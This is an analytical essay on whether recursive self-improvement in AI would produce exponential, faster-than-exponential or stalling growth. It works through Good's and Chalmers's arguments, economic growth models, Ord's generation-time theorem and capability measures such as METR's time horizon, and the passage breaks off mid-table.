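# Would Recursive Self-Improvement Sustain Exponential Growth in Machine Intelligence, or Stall?

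## The claim, the objection and the terms of the dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more, though humans may still do part of the work. Writers on machine intelligence have argued for six decades about where this process would lead. Some expect progress to speed up until machines are far more intelligent than people. Others expect a burst of progress that dies away, because the remaining problems get harder and because research consumes chips, power, data and time that nobody can increase at will. Steady exponential growth, in which capability rises by the same percentage every year, lies between these outcomes.

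The classic argument for the speeding-up comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", he concluded, and human intelligence would be left far behind. The word "unquestionably" covers a good deal. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

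1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that beats every human at all intellectual activities will design better machines than humans can.
3. The better machine can repeat the step, and so can its successors.
4. Each step is large enough, and comes soon enough, for the series to reach something far beyond human intelligence.

Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. He more or less took for granted that this step would repeat, and that the steps would be big and quick enough to matter. Most of the later dispute is about those two assumptions.

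### Chalmers's proportionality premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument as three separate claims, so that a critic can see exactly what to deny. He distinguishes AI of at least average human intelligence, "AI+" that exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++" that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its abilities, such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine.

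Chalmers expects human-level AI to be possible partly because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. For the move to AI+, he relies on the fact that people can usually improve software soon after it first works. For the move from AI+ to AI++, he uses a more careful version of Good's argument. He requires every later system to exceed its maker by at least the margin by which the first AI+ exceeds its own. To guarantee this, he needs the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

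Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose the maker's intelligence is 1 and the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent.

| Gain from each generation to the next | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 107 | none |
| 10% at first, each gain 5% smaller than the one before | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

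Chalmers himself offers the halving series in the bottom row as a way the thesis might fail. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, yet the series never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. An explosion therefore doesn't follow from each machine being able to design a better one. It depends on the size of the successive gains, and the middle row suggests that even a slight decline in the gains from one generation to the next can reduce a hundredfold rise to a sevenfold one.

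Chalmers thinks the gains would hold up from one generation to the next. If anything, he expects a 10 percent increase in intelligence to produce breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent in the next generation. He cites Alan Turing, whose design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, he says, yet who designed the computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He adds that the thesis need not hold forever. If a hundredfold increase counts as superintelligence, 49 generations of 10 percent gains would be enough.

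In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the Turing example samples one moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and a sceptic can grant that returns were high then. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed had no obvious ability to design anything. These objections seem to defeat the example as evidence for sustained growth, but they leave open how fast the returns fall, which we would need to know to choose between the rows of the table.

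The meaning of "proportionate" also depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. Machines scoring 100, 110 and 121 gain 10 percent each time, but the logarithms of their scores rise by equal amounts, which are a shrinking percentage of the total. He therefore accepts only measures that agree well enough with ordinary judgments of intelligence. This is reasonable, but many different measures could qualify, and the same problem arises with the measures researchers use today.

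### Feedback, automation, acceleration and infinity

People on both sides often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) opens with a table of definitions meant to distinguish them.

Feedback is the weakest notion. A system has a feedback loop when its outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies arguably have such loops (engineers design computers on computers), and AI has had them for a long time. A feedback loop alone therefore doesn't show whether progress will speed up.

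Automation concerns who does the research. Cunningham and colleagues use "R&D automatability" for the stage at which AI can, without human help, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. A company might reach that stage and still employ people, because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly. Some writers define recursive self-improvement as full automation. Full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, though some writers treat it as if it did. Progress could slow even in a laboratory where AI systems do all the research. They might double the efficiency of their own training methods in a year, then need two years for the next doubling, despite having become better researchers, because the easy improvements are gone.

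The argument depends on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up while all outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, are held fixed. Otherwise, if a company's models improve faster and faster while it also buys more chips every month, the chips may explain the whole effect. Self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation, since AI systems that do only part of the research could in principle strengthen the feedback loop enough to produce it.

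Growth to infinity in finite time is a much stronger idea, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for it. Chalmers takes the simplest example from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Physics rules this out, as Chalmers says. But he and Good both use "intelligence explosion" in its usual, looser sense of a rapid escalation of AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. A physical limit would refute that looser claim only if the limit were low, and Chalmers sees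 little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near it.

The ability that amplifies itself should also be distinguished from other abilities. Chalmers notes that this ability might be something like programming skill, and that whether others rise with it is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues similarly describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems get rapidly better at improving algorithms while the broader abilities that matter to the economy lag behind. Someone could therefore correctly predict self-improvement in the laboratory but be wrong about its effects elsewhere.

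### Three outcomes, and the reasons for a stall

With outside inputs fixed, the loop can behave in three ways, depending on how the percentage growth rate changes as the technology improves. If the rate falls, the process fizzles. If it stays the same, growth is exponential. If it rises, there is a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call the exponential case a "knife-edge", because the forces that speed research up must exactly balance those that slow it down. This counts against the expectation that a self-improving system, left to itself, will settle into steady exponential growth.

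A process that fizzles may still improve forever, but at a falling percentage rate, and it may look healthy from outside as long as people keep adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation places today's loop in this range, though they think the loop is getting stronger. Exponential growth alone does not amount to an explosion. At 2 percent a year, as Thorstad points out, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years; with a doubling every two years, it takes about twenty. Acceleration can also be temporary. If AI helps with only some of the algorithms that go into a model, progress may speed up until the other algorithms hold it back.

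Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come near human intelligence, but he denies that growth in their intelligence would be sustained over several orders of magnitude. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say it would, because so many fast-growing quantities have flattened out.

Critics expect a stall for several reasons. One is that progress may depend on breakthroughs. On a view of science associated with the historian Thomas Kuhn, the big advances are conceptual changes that nobody can schedule, so a system that is superb at refining existing methods might still get stuck waiting for the next one. Another is that ideas get harder to find, which Thorstad compares to fishing in a pond where people have already caught the unwary fish. A third is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole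 becomes at most ten times faster. A fourth is physical and economic limits, such as the heat a circuit can stand and the billions of dollars a new chip factory costs.

Chalmers had already conceded that most feedback loops in nature die down because they lack resources such as energy. But he expected the foreseeable supply to last for many generations of AI+, and he thought the process was more likely to be stopped deliberately, by humans or machines, than to die down on its own.

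### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

Testing these arguments requires measurable quantities. The easiest to measure is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a growth rate of about fourfold a year for the largest training runs over the past decade. Compute has grown this fast because each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar and companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars.

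Algorithmic efficiency measures how well developers use that computation. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so a method that reaches the same level with a third of the compute triples it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, developers could match its performance at predicting text with about one seven-hundredth of the compute, a gain of roughly 2.5 times a year. Other estimates they list range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on model size and how much of the development process is counted. The loop acts most directly on this rate, which nobody knows very well.

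Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its chips and halves the computation it needs quadruples its effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply annual factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, get 11.25, and round down to about tenfold a year. A loop running on a fixed stock of chips could increase effective compute only through the algorithmic factor, which is why the sceptics care so much about whether algorithms can keep improving without new hardware.

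Scaling laws partly describe how more effective compute improves a model. They are empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its number of adjustable parameters and the compute and data used to train it. They are usually power laws, in which every tenfold increase in an input cuts the error by about the same percentage. Genewein and colleagues describe these laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and note that simple versions sometimes break down. The laws also predict only error on a test, and don't show how much a given drop in error improves a model's skill at research.

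Economists express links of this kind as elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If 1 percent more researchers produced half a percent more discoveries, the elasticity would be 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes. If better algorithms raise capability, and capability raises the rate of discovery, the elasticity of the whole chain is the product of the elasticities of its two links.

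Chalmers's premise, the proportionality thesis, can be restated as an elasticity of at least 1 between a machine's intelligence and the intelligence of what it can design. In his series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, the elasticity is one half. Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly different quantity, the response of the rate of improvement to the level of efficiency already reached, but the dividing line is also 1. Restating the premise this way is useful because researchers can try to estimate an elasticity, whereas it is hard to imagine an experiment on the thesis as Chalmers wrote it.

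### Two yardsticks of capability

Estimating it requires a measure of capability, and researchers mostly reach for one of two. Both have real flaws.

The research organisation Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare AI models from different years. Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) tend to stop being informative within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, because the best models come close to full marks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, so that even models that never took the same useful test can be compared. Epoch AI set the units by convention, assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 at its medium setting. A score makes sense only when translated into expected results on particular benchmarks, so a score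 of 165 does not mean "10 percent more intelligent" than 150. In Epoch AI's table of record scores, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, stands at about 147. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model runs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on the tasks, runs each model around eight times on each one, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. *Measuring AI Ability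 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also acknowledges that the original tasks were all software engineering and research problems, and that AI ability varies a lot from one type of task to another. That selection may be roughly right for the narrow loop inside a laboratory, but it is plainly wrong for broad claims about intelligence.

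The two measures also raise the problem of scales again. METR's horizon has grown exponentially while the ECI has risen linearly, although both cover much the same succession of models. The two trends are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates on which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the ECI, so effective compute growing tenfold a year would produce very nearly the straight line that Epoch reports. Machine intelligence has therefore grown exponentially on METR's scale but not on the ECI. A real acceleration should appear on both, as a steeper line on the ECI and a shorter doubling time for METR's horizon. But because spending on chips has also risen, even that would not show whether the loop was sustaining itself.

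## The growth laws a self-improving system could follow

To find out when a loop would speed up without more outside inputs, most modellers write it as a differential equation, which gives the speed at which a quantity changes in terms of its present size. The simplest one that allows every outcome in dispute is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A measures how good the AI systems are, such as by their algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly better systems speed up further improvement. If p is 1, a system twice as good improves twice as fast, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If p is 0.5, a system twice as good improves only 1.4 times as fast, and the percentage rate falls. If p is 1.2, it improves 2.3 times as fast, and the percentage rate rises.

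Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year, which makes A double every year when p is 1.

| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12 | 88 years |
| 1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 32 | 128 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 15 | 367 | over 40 million | 5.4 years |

With p at 0.5, A rises indefinitely, but its percentage growth rate falls by nearly two-thirds in the first five years. With p at 1.2, the percentage growth rate more than triples over the same period, and A reaches infinity after about 7.2 years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity and the growth that leads to it singular growth.

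In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that growth reaches infinity in finite time for any exponent p above 1. Moving p closer to 1 only postpones the date. With the same starting point and k, an exponent of 1.01 would put the singularity about 144 years away.

Growth in this model is exponential only if p equals exactly 1, and nothing in the equation keeps p at that value.

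Whether p is slightly above or below 1 matters less over a limited range of growth. A takes about 14 years to rise a thousandfold with p at 0.9, 10 years with p at 1, and about 7 with p at 1.1. With p at 0.9, the loop fizzles in the sense that its percentage growth rate falls forever, but that rate has only halved by the time A has risen a thousandfold. An early stall would require an exponent well below 1, or some further limit that the equation leaves out.

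Some economists have tried to show that knowledge must grow exponentially by ruling out the alternatives. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes work which holds that a plausible growth law for knowledge can't reach infinity in finite time, which rules out exponents above 1, or start from zero at a definite date in the past, which rules out exponents below 1. That leaves only exponential growth, which has an exponent of exactly 1. Sandberg objects that a simple model doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains singularities, and physicists take them to mark where the theory stops applying. Human population fitted a curve heading for infinity quite well until about 1970, then departed from it.

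This seems right to methodologists and modellers in most other fields. An infinity in the equation neither refutes the claim that AI progress could accelerate for a while nor shows how long the acceleration would last.

### Where the exponent comes from

So far p is only a number. To connect it to research, modellers mostly use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

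dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff multiplies output by only about 1.5, because people working at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time A doubles, the percentage improvement a fixed staff achieves in a year falls to about 71 percent of what it was.

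With a fixed staff, p is 1 − β, which is below 1 because β is positive, so progress fizzles. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by steady growth in the number of researchers. If research effort grows by a constant percentage each year, A eventually does too, and the ratio of A's growth rate to that of research effort is λ/β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this ratio the returns to research effort, written here as r. If r is 0.5 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by about 2 percent a year. Because r compares two growth rates, researchers can try to estimate it from historical records of any technology.

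Now let AI systems do all the research. If the company's stock of computing power is C, and A measures how efficiently its systems use computation, then the amount of AI labour is L = C·A. Doubling the efficiency lets the company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this reduces to the earlier growth law with exponent p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is greater than 1 exactly when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1.

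The condition compares how much research output rises with how much harder further gains become as A grows. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, r is 0.75. Doubling A then doubles the automated workforce, which raises research output about 1.5 times, but it also makes each further percentage gain about 1.7 times as hard. Every doubling therefore takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. If β were 0.5, making r 1.2, the difficulty would rise only 1.4 times, and each doubling would take about 7 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would then take about 15 years in total.

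The value of r determines whether a loop grows faster or slower than exponentially, but not how quickly it departs from exponential growth. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, r is also 2, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time. Even a confident estimate of r would therefore not be enough to predict how long an acceleration would last.

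Cunningham and colleagues find the same border by adding up feedback loops. In Jones's equation, existing technology affects new discoveries directly with an elasticity of 1 − β. Automated researchers add a second loop, whose elasticity in this simple case is λ. The total exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β. Their version is more general because it lets the elasticities change as the technology improves, so a loop may start above the border and later drop below it.

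In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) apply this reasoning to a company that fully automates its AI research and then adds no hardware. They conclude that the feedback would probably outweigh the diminishing returns, although that depends on disputed estimates of r. The derivation also assumes that AI systems can fully replace human researchers and that no other scarce input, such as computing power for experiments, limits their research. It requires estimates of efficiency in running AI systems, but most measurements are of efficiency in training them. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at roughly similar rates.

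Another assumption, that the automated researchers become more numerous but never more able, works in the other direction. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a 2026 paper on these models, remarks that the equation therefore models an explosion in labour rather than in intelligence. He thinks it may give something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more capable wherever that was more effective.

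### Solomonoff and Moravec

Computer scientists described loops of this kind well before economists did. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) observed that the price of computing had been halving about every four years. He reasoned that if machines took over the work of improving computers, they would shorten the halving time, which would give them more computing power and shorten it again.

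Ord attributes to Solomonoff the series of ever-shorter doublings that Chalmers took from Yudkowsky, which reaches infinity after four years. Solomonoff's own equations are less simple, because his machines join the human researchers instead of replacing them, and because somebody has to buy the machines. Let c be the size of the combined research community, starting at 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. Then

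dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

R is the rate of spending on machines. A rate of 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. In the second equation, computing power per dollar, x, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set a at 0.1733 so that x would double every four years if the community stayed at its starting size.

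The community becomes infinite after 4.62 years if the budget, R, is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. A budget one hundredth the size therefore makes the singularity take less than five times as long to arrive. The budget matters mainly at the start, and after that falling prices drive most of the growth.

In Jones's terms, Solomonoff had set λ to 1 and β to 0, meaning that twice as many researchers make twice the percentage progress and that improvements never get harder to find. An explosion is unsurprising under those assumptions. He knew that the weak point was assuming computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers had moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and he could offer only "a faith based on performance of the past" that new technologies would follow. He also took the infinity in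 his equations as a sign that they break down as they approach it. He claimed only that the community could plausibly grow a hundredfold in about 11 years.

In an afterthought, he gave a reason to expect little trouble from duplicated effort. Human scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything they hold. A machine n times as large might therefore be much more than n times as productive. This is only a guess, though a reasonable one. If it is right, λ in Jones's equation would be above 1, and the condition for acceleration would be easier to meet.

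Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how far one could weaken such assumptions and still get a singularity. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computing power. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, so V grows exponentially with W. This gives the familiar exponential growth of computing power over time if people produce knowledge at a steady pace, but a singularity if computers produce it at a rate proportional to V.

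He then decided that this was "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them, and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. So he tried relationships in which computing power rises more slowly with knowledge. The loop produces exponential growth if computing power is proportional to knowledge, and again produces a singularity if it is proportional to the square of knowledge. These are the growth law's cases of p = 1 and p = 2, with a small constant added for the human contribution.

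Moravec used the square because he expected knowledge to make each computer more powerful and also to increase the number of computers. The second effect is growth in hardware, and without it his reasoning makes the growth rate proportional to knowledge itself, which gives only exponential growth. Because the result depends on whether hardware can grow, it is worth checking what any model of this kind holds fixed.

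### Growth faster than exponential but never infinite

In the growth law, any loop that beats an exponential also reaches infinity. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published in August, shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula kA^p. Ord replaces it with an unspecified function:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth eventually outruns every exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, rises without limit. This alone does not guarantee a singularity, in which A reaches infinity in finite time. A takes a time of dA/f(A) to increase by a small amount dA, so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If f(A) stays positive throughout and this integral is finite, there is a singularity.

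Some functions pass the first test and fail the second. If f(A) is A·log(A), then A squares itself at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, so growth is doubly exponential, but A never becomes infinite in finite time. Moravec found the same thing in 2003 with a nearly identical formula, and also noticed that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity.

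Ord suggests one way a real loop could follow such a law. If A is the number of AI systems doing research, and each system's productivity is proportional to log(A) because the systems learn a little from one another, then total progress is proportional to A·log(A). Sandberg reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument about networks in a discussion with Moravec, assuming that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users. Ord admits that the range of suitable functions is narrow, that a little duplicated effort or a slight increase in the difficulty of ideas would push the loop out of it, and that the case would be a minor one if the mathematics ended there.

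### Improvement in steps

An AI company improves its systems in discrete steps. It designs a model, trains it, tests it and uses it to help develop the next one. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that smooth growth is a simplification of a process that moves in small steps. Ord shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on this simplification.

Suppose the gain equals the square of the current level. As a differential equation with k equal to 1 and a starting level of 1, this rule makes the level infinite after one unit of time. Applied in steps, the same rule takes the level from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but the level is finite after every step. If each step takes the same time, the level never becomes infinite. A faster rule would not change this, since any finite number of finite steps gives a finite result.

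A singularity is possible only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite time, so the steps must get shorter and shorter. Ord uses the term generation time for the time one trip round the loop takes. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the successive generation times. His theorem says that growth in steps is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains add up to an infinite total.

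Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times sum to infinity, the system completes only finitely many steps before any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling no matter how many steps the system takes. When both conditions hold, the system takes infinitely many steps before some finite date, and A passes every finite level before then.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, so they meet the first condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. Moravec's distinction between proportional and squared speed-ups applies here too. If speed rises in proportion to the generation number, so that the hundredth generation works a hundred times as fast as the first, there is no singularity. If speed rises with the square of the generation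 number, so that the hundredth generation works ten thousand times as fast, all the generations together take about 1.6 times as long as the first. Ord notes that the exact threshold lies only slightly above the proportional case.

The size of the gains hardly affects the classification. Ord compares two loops, of which only the second has a singularity. In the first, the nth step takes a time of 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A.

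Suppose both loops start at 1. After four steps, and about two units of time, the loop without a singularity has reached a number with 620 digits. The loop with the singularity has reached about 3, and its singularity is about 100 units of time away. Ord's theorem is correct, but a singular loop isn't necessarily fast or dangerous. Someone worried about sudden changes in AI capability should be far more worried about the loop that the theorem classifies as milder.

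### A floor on the generation time

If generation times can never fall below some minimum, their total is infinite and the theorem rules out singular growth. Ord thinks it very unlikely that they could get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but a fixed model that keeps doing this would probably run out of improvements soon. Developing better methods of initial training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

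Eth and Davidson had already addressed part of this problem by pointing out that more efficient algorithms shorten training runs, so each generation could take less time to produce than the one before. This would shorten the loop considerably, but it would produce a singularity only if the shortening continued without end. Eth and Davidson do not claim that it would, and Ord expects training times to reach a limit.

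A minimum generation time would cap the growth rate, but it would not stall growth. Suppose each generation improves the systems by 20 percent. With one generation a year, A grows by 20 percent a year. With one a month it grows about ninefold a year, and with one a week about 13,000-fold. If a week were the shortest possible generation time, growth would settle at that last rate.

Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would start as an exponential at human speed, then become super-exponential as AI systems took over more of the research and the generation time fell. Once the generation time reached its floor, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until A approached some ceiling.

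The simple growth law gives steady exponential growth only if p equals 1 from the beginning. The floor removes that requirement by stopping the percentage rate from rising, but whether the rate falls still depends on the disputed question of diminishing returns. Ord assumes that every trip round the loop brings the same percentage gain, which is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If ideas get harder to find and a larger automated workforce doesn't make up for it, the gain per trip shrinks and the loop fizzles after its burst of speed.

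Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time, which is what people usually report. Imagine a company whose loop always takes a year, and whose systems improve 2-fold in the first year, 4-fold in the second and 16-fold in the third. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then to three, just as it would at the start of the series that ends in a singularity after finitely many years. But this loop can never become singular, because its generation time stays at one year. METR's reports of shorter doubling times for the length of tasks AI systems can complete could be evidence of super-exponential growth, but they can't show that growth is singular.

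Ord gives another example of how easy it is to read too much into such figures. In it, a measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year but still be finite at every later date. A reader of the economic models might wrongly conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity.

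### How the yardstick changes the curve

All of this depends on what A measures. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the time. Felten pointed out that over more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, while their computing power grew exponentially and their algorithms improved at a similar pace. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence will produce only linear gains in its ability to design the next one. Intelligence would then grow only a little faster than a straight line.

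Ord's paper contains an answer to this, though he doesn't discuss Felten. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. So the same programs that improved linearly in Elo improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and nothing in the game makes one description more correct than the other.

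The straight line in Felten's chess data can't support his conclusion that machine design has sharply diminishing returns, because nobody knows whether the ability to design machines behaves more like a chess rating or more like the odds of winning. The conclusion may still be right.

Exponential growth does not stay exponential under every change of scale, since it becomes linear when we take logarithms. Super-exponential growth often changes form too. Singular growth, in which a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, is more robust. If a quantity grows this way, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the same holds for any two measures that can only go to infinity together. Choosing between a score and its logarithm therefore does not affect whether there is a singularity, but it greatly affects claims about acceleration, which are what most people argue about.

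Algorithmic efficiency avoids some of this trouble, because doubling it has a definite meaning in the model: twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. That is a good reason to prefer it to a benchmark score, but it may miss much of what people mean by intelligence. Ord points out that even unlimited computation might not make today's kind of system good at work that no algorithm can reliably grade, because recent training methods depend heavily on answers that a computer can check.

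Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often use the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it fails. A system that fails on average once in 10 hours completes a one-hour task about 90 percent of the time. One that fails once in 100 hours completes it about 99 percent of the time, and one that never fails always completes it. Between the first system and the last, the mean time between failures rises to infinity, but the success rate rises by only about 10 percentage points. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where the first mathematical description contained an infinity that physicists eventually removed by changing the coordinates.

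METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon could do tasks of the kind METR uses, of any length, with perfect reliability. Ord notes that it could still lack abilities those tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning efficiently from a few examples. The horizon also measures task length, not speed, so even a sharp rise in it need not shorten the generation time.

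The same difficulty affects any attempt to predict the loop's future from its present behaviour. In the first worked example, A reached 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 after a year with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 1.2. Those curves later separate by factors of millions, but nobody could have told them apart after one year, because the gap was far smaller than the disagreement among estimates of algorithmic progress. Better measurements would narrow the range.

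Ord shows that even perfect measurements over a short period would not be enough to predict a singularity unless we already knew the form of the growth law. A singularity depends on the whole path from the present level upwards, and faster progress on one part of the path can make up for slower progress on another. An elasticity above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. Ord would also look at how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall, and he suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

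## Whether every exponential process must level off

None of the growth laws described so far includes a ceiling. In them A rises for ever or reaches infinity, and real quantities do neither. Bacteria double until they fill the dish. An epidemic spreads until it runs short of people to infect, and a new product sells faster and faster until most of the likely buyers own one. Some sceptics think AI progress will go the same way, whatever the exponent in its growth law. Their argument is short:

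1. Every process that grows exponentially eventually meets a limit and levels off.
2. AI progress, including any progress that AI systems bring about themselves, is such a process.
3. Therefore AI progress will level off.

Hardly anyone who expects sustained exponential growth denies that it must eventually level off. Ord writes in his Forethought paper that he isn't sure anybody in the field expects A to become infinite. Genewein and colleagues think that frictions typically bend such growth into an S shape long before any singularity, but say nobody knows when this would happen to AI research. The argument therefore bears on the dispute only if the ceiling is low or close.

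### The logistic curve

The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth never follows an exponential. It follows an S-curve, he says, and the early part of an S-curve merely looks exponential. His model is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population in a limited habitat:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. The first part, kA, is ordinary exponential growth, and the bracket is the share of the ceiling that A has yet to fill. When A is 1 percent of K, the percentage growth rate is still 99 percent of what it was at the start. The rate falls to half its starting value when A reaches half of K, and approaches zero as A nears K.

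Suppose A starts at 1 and at first doubles every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
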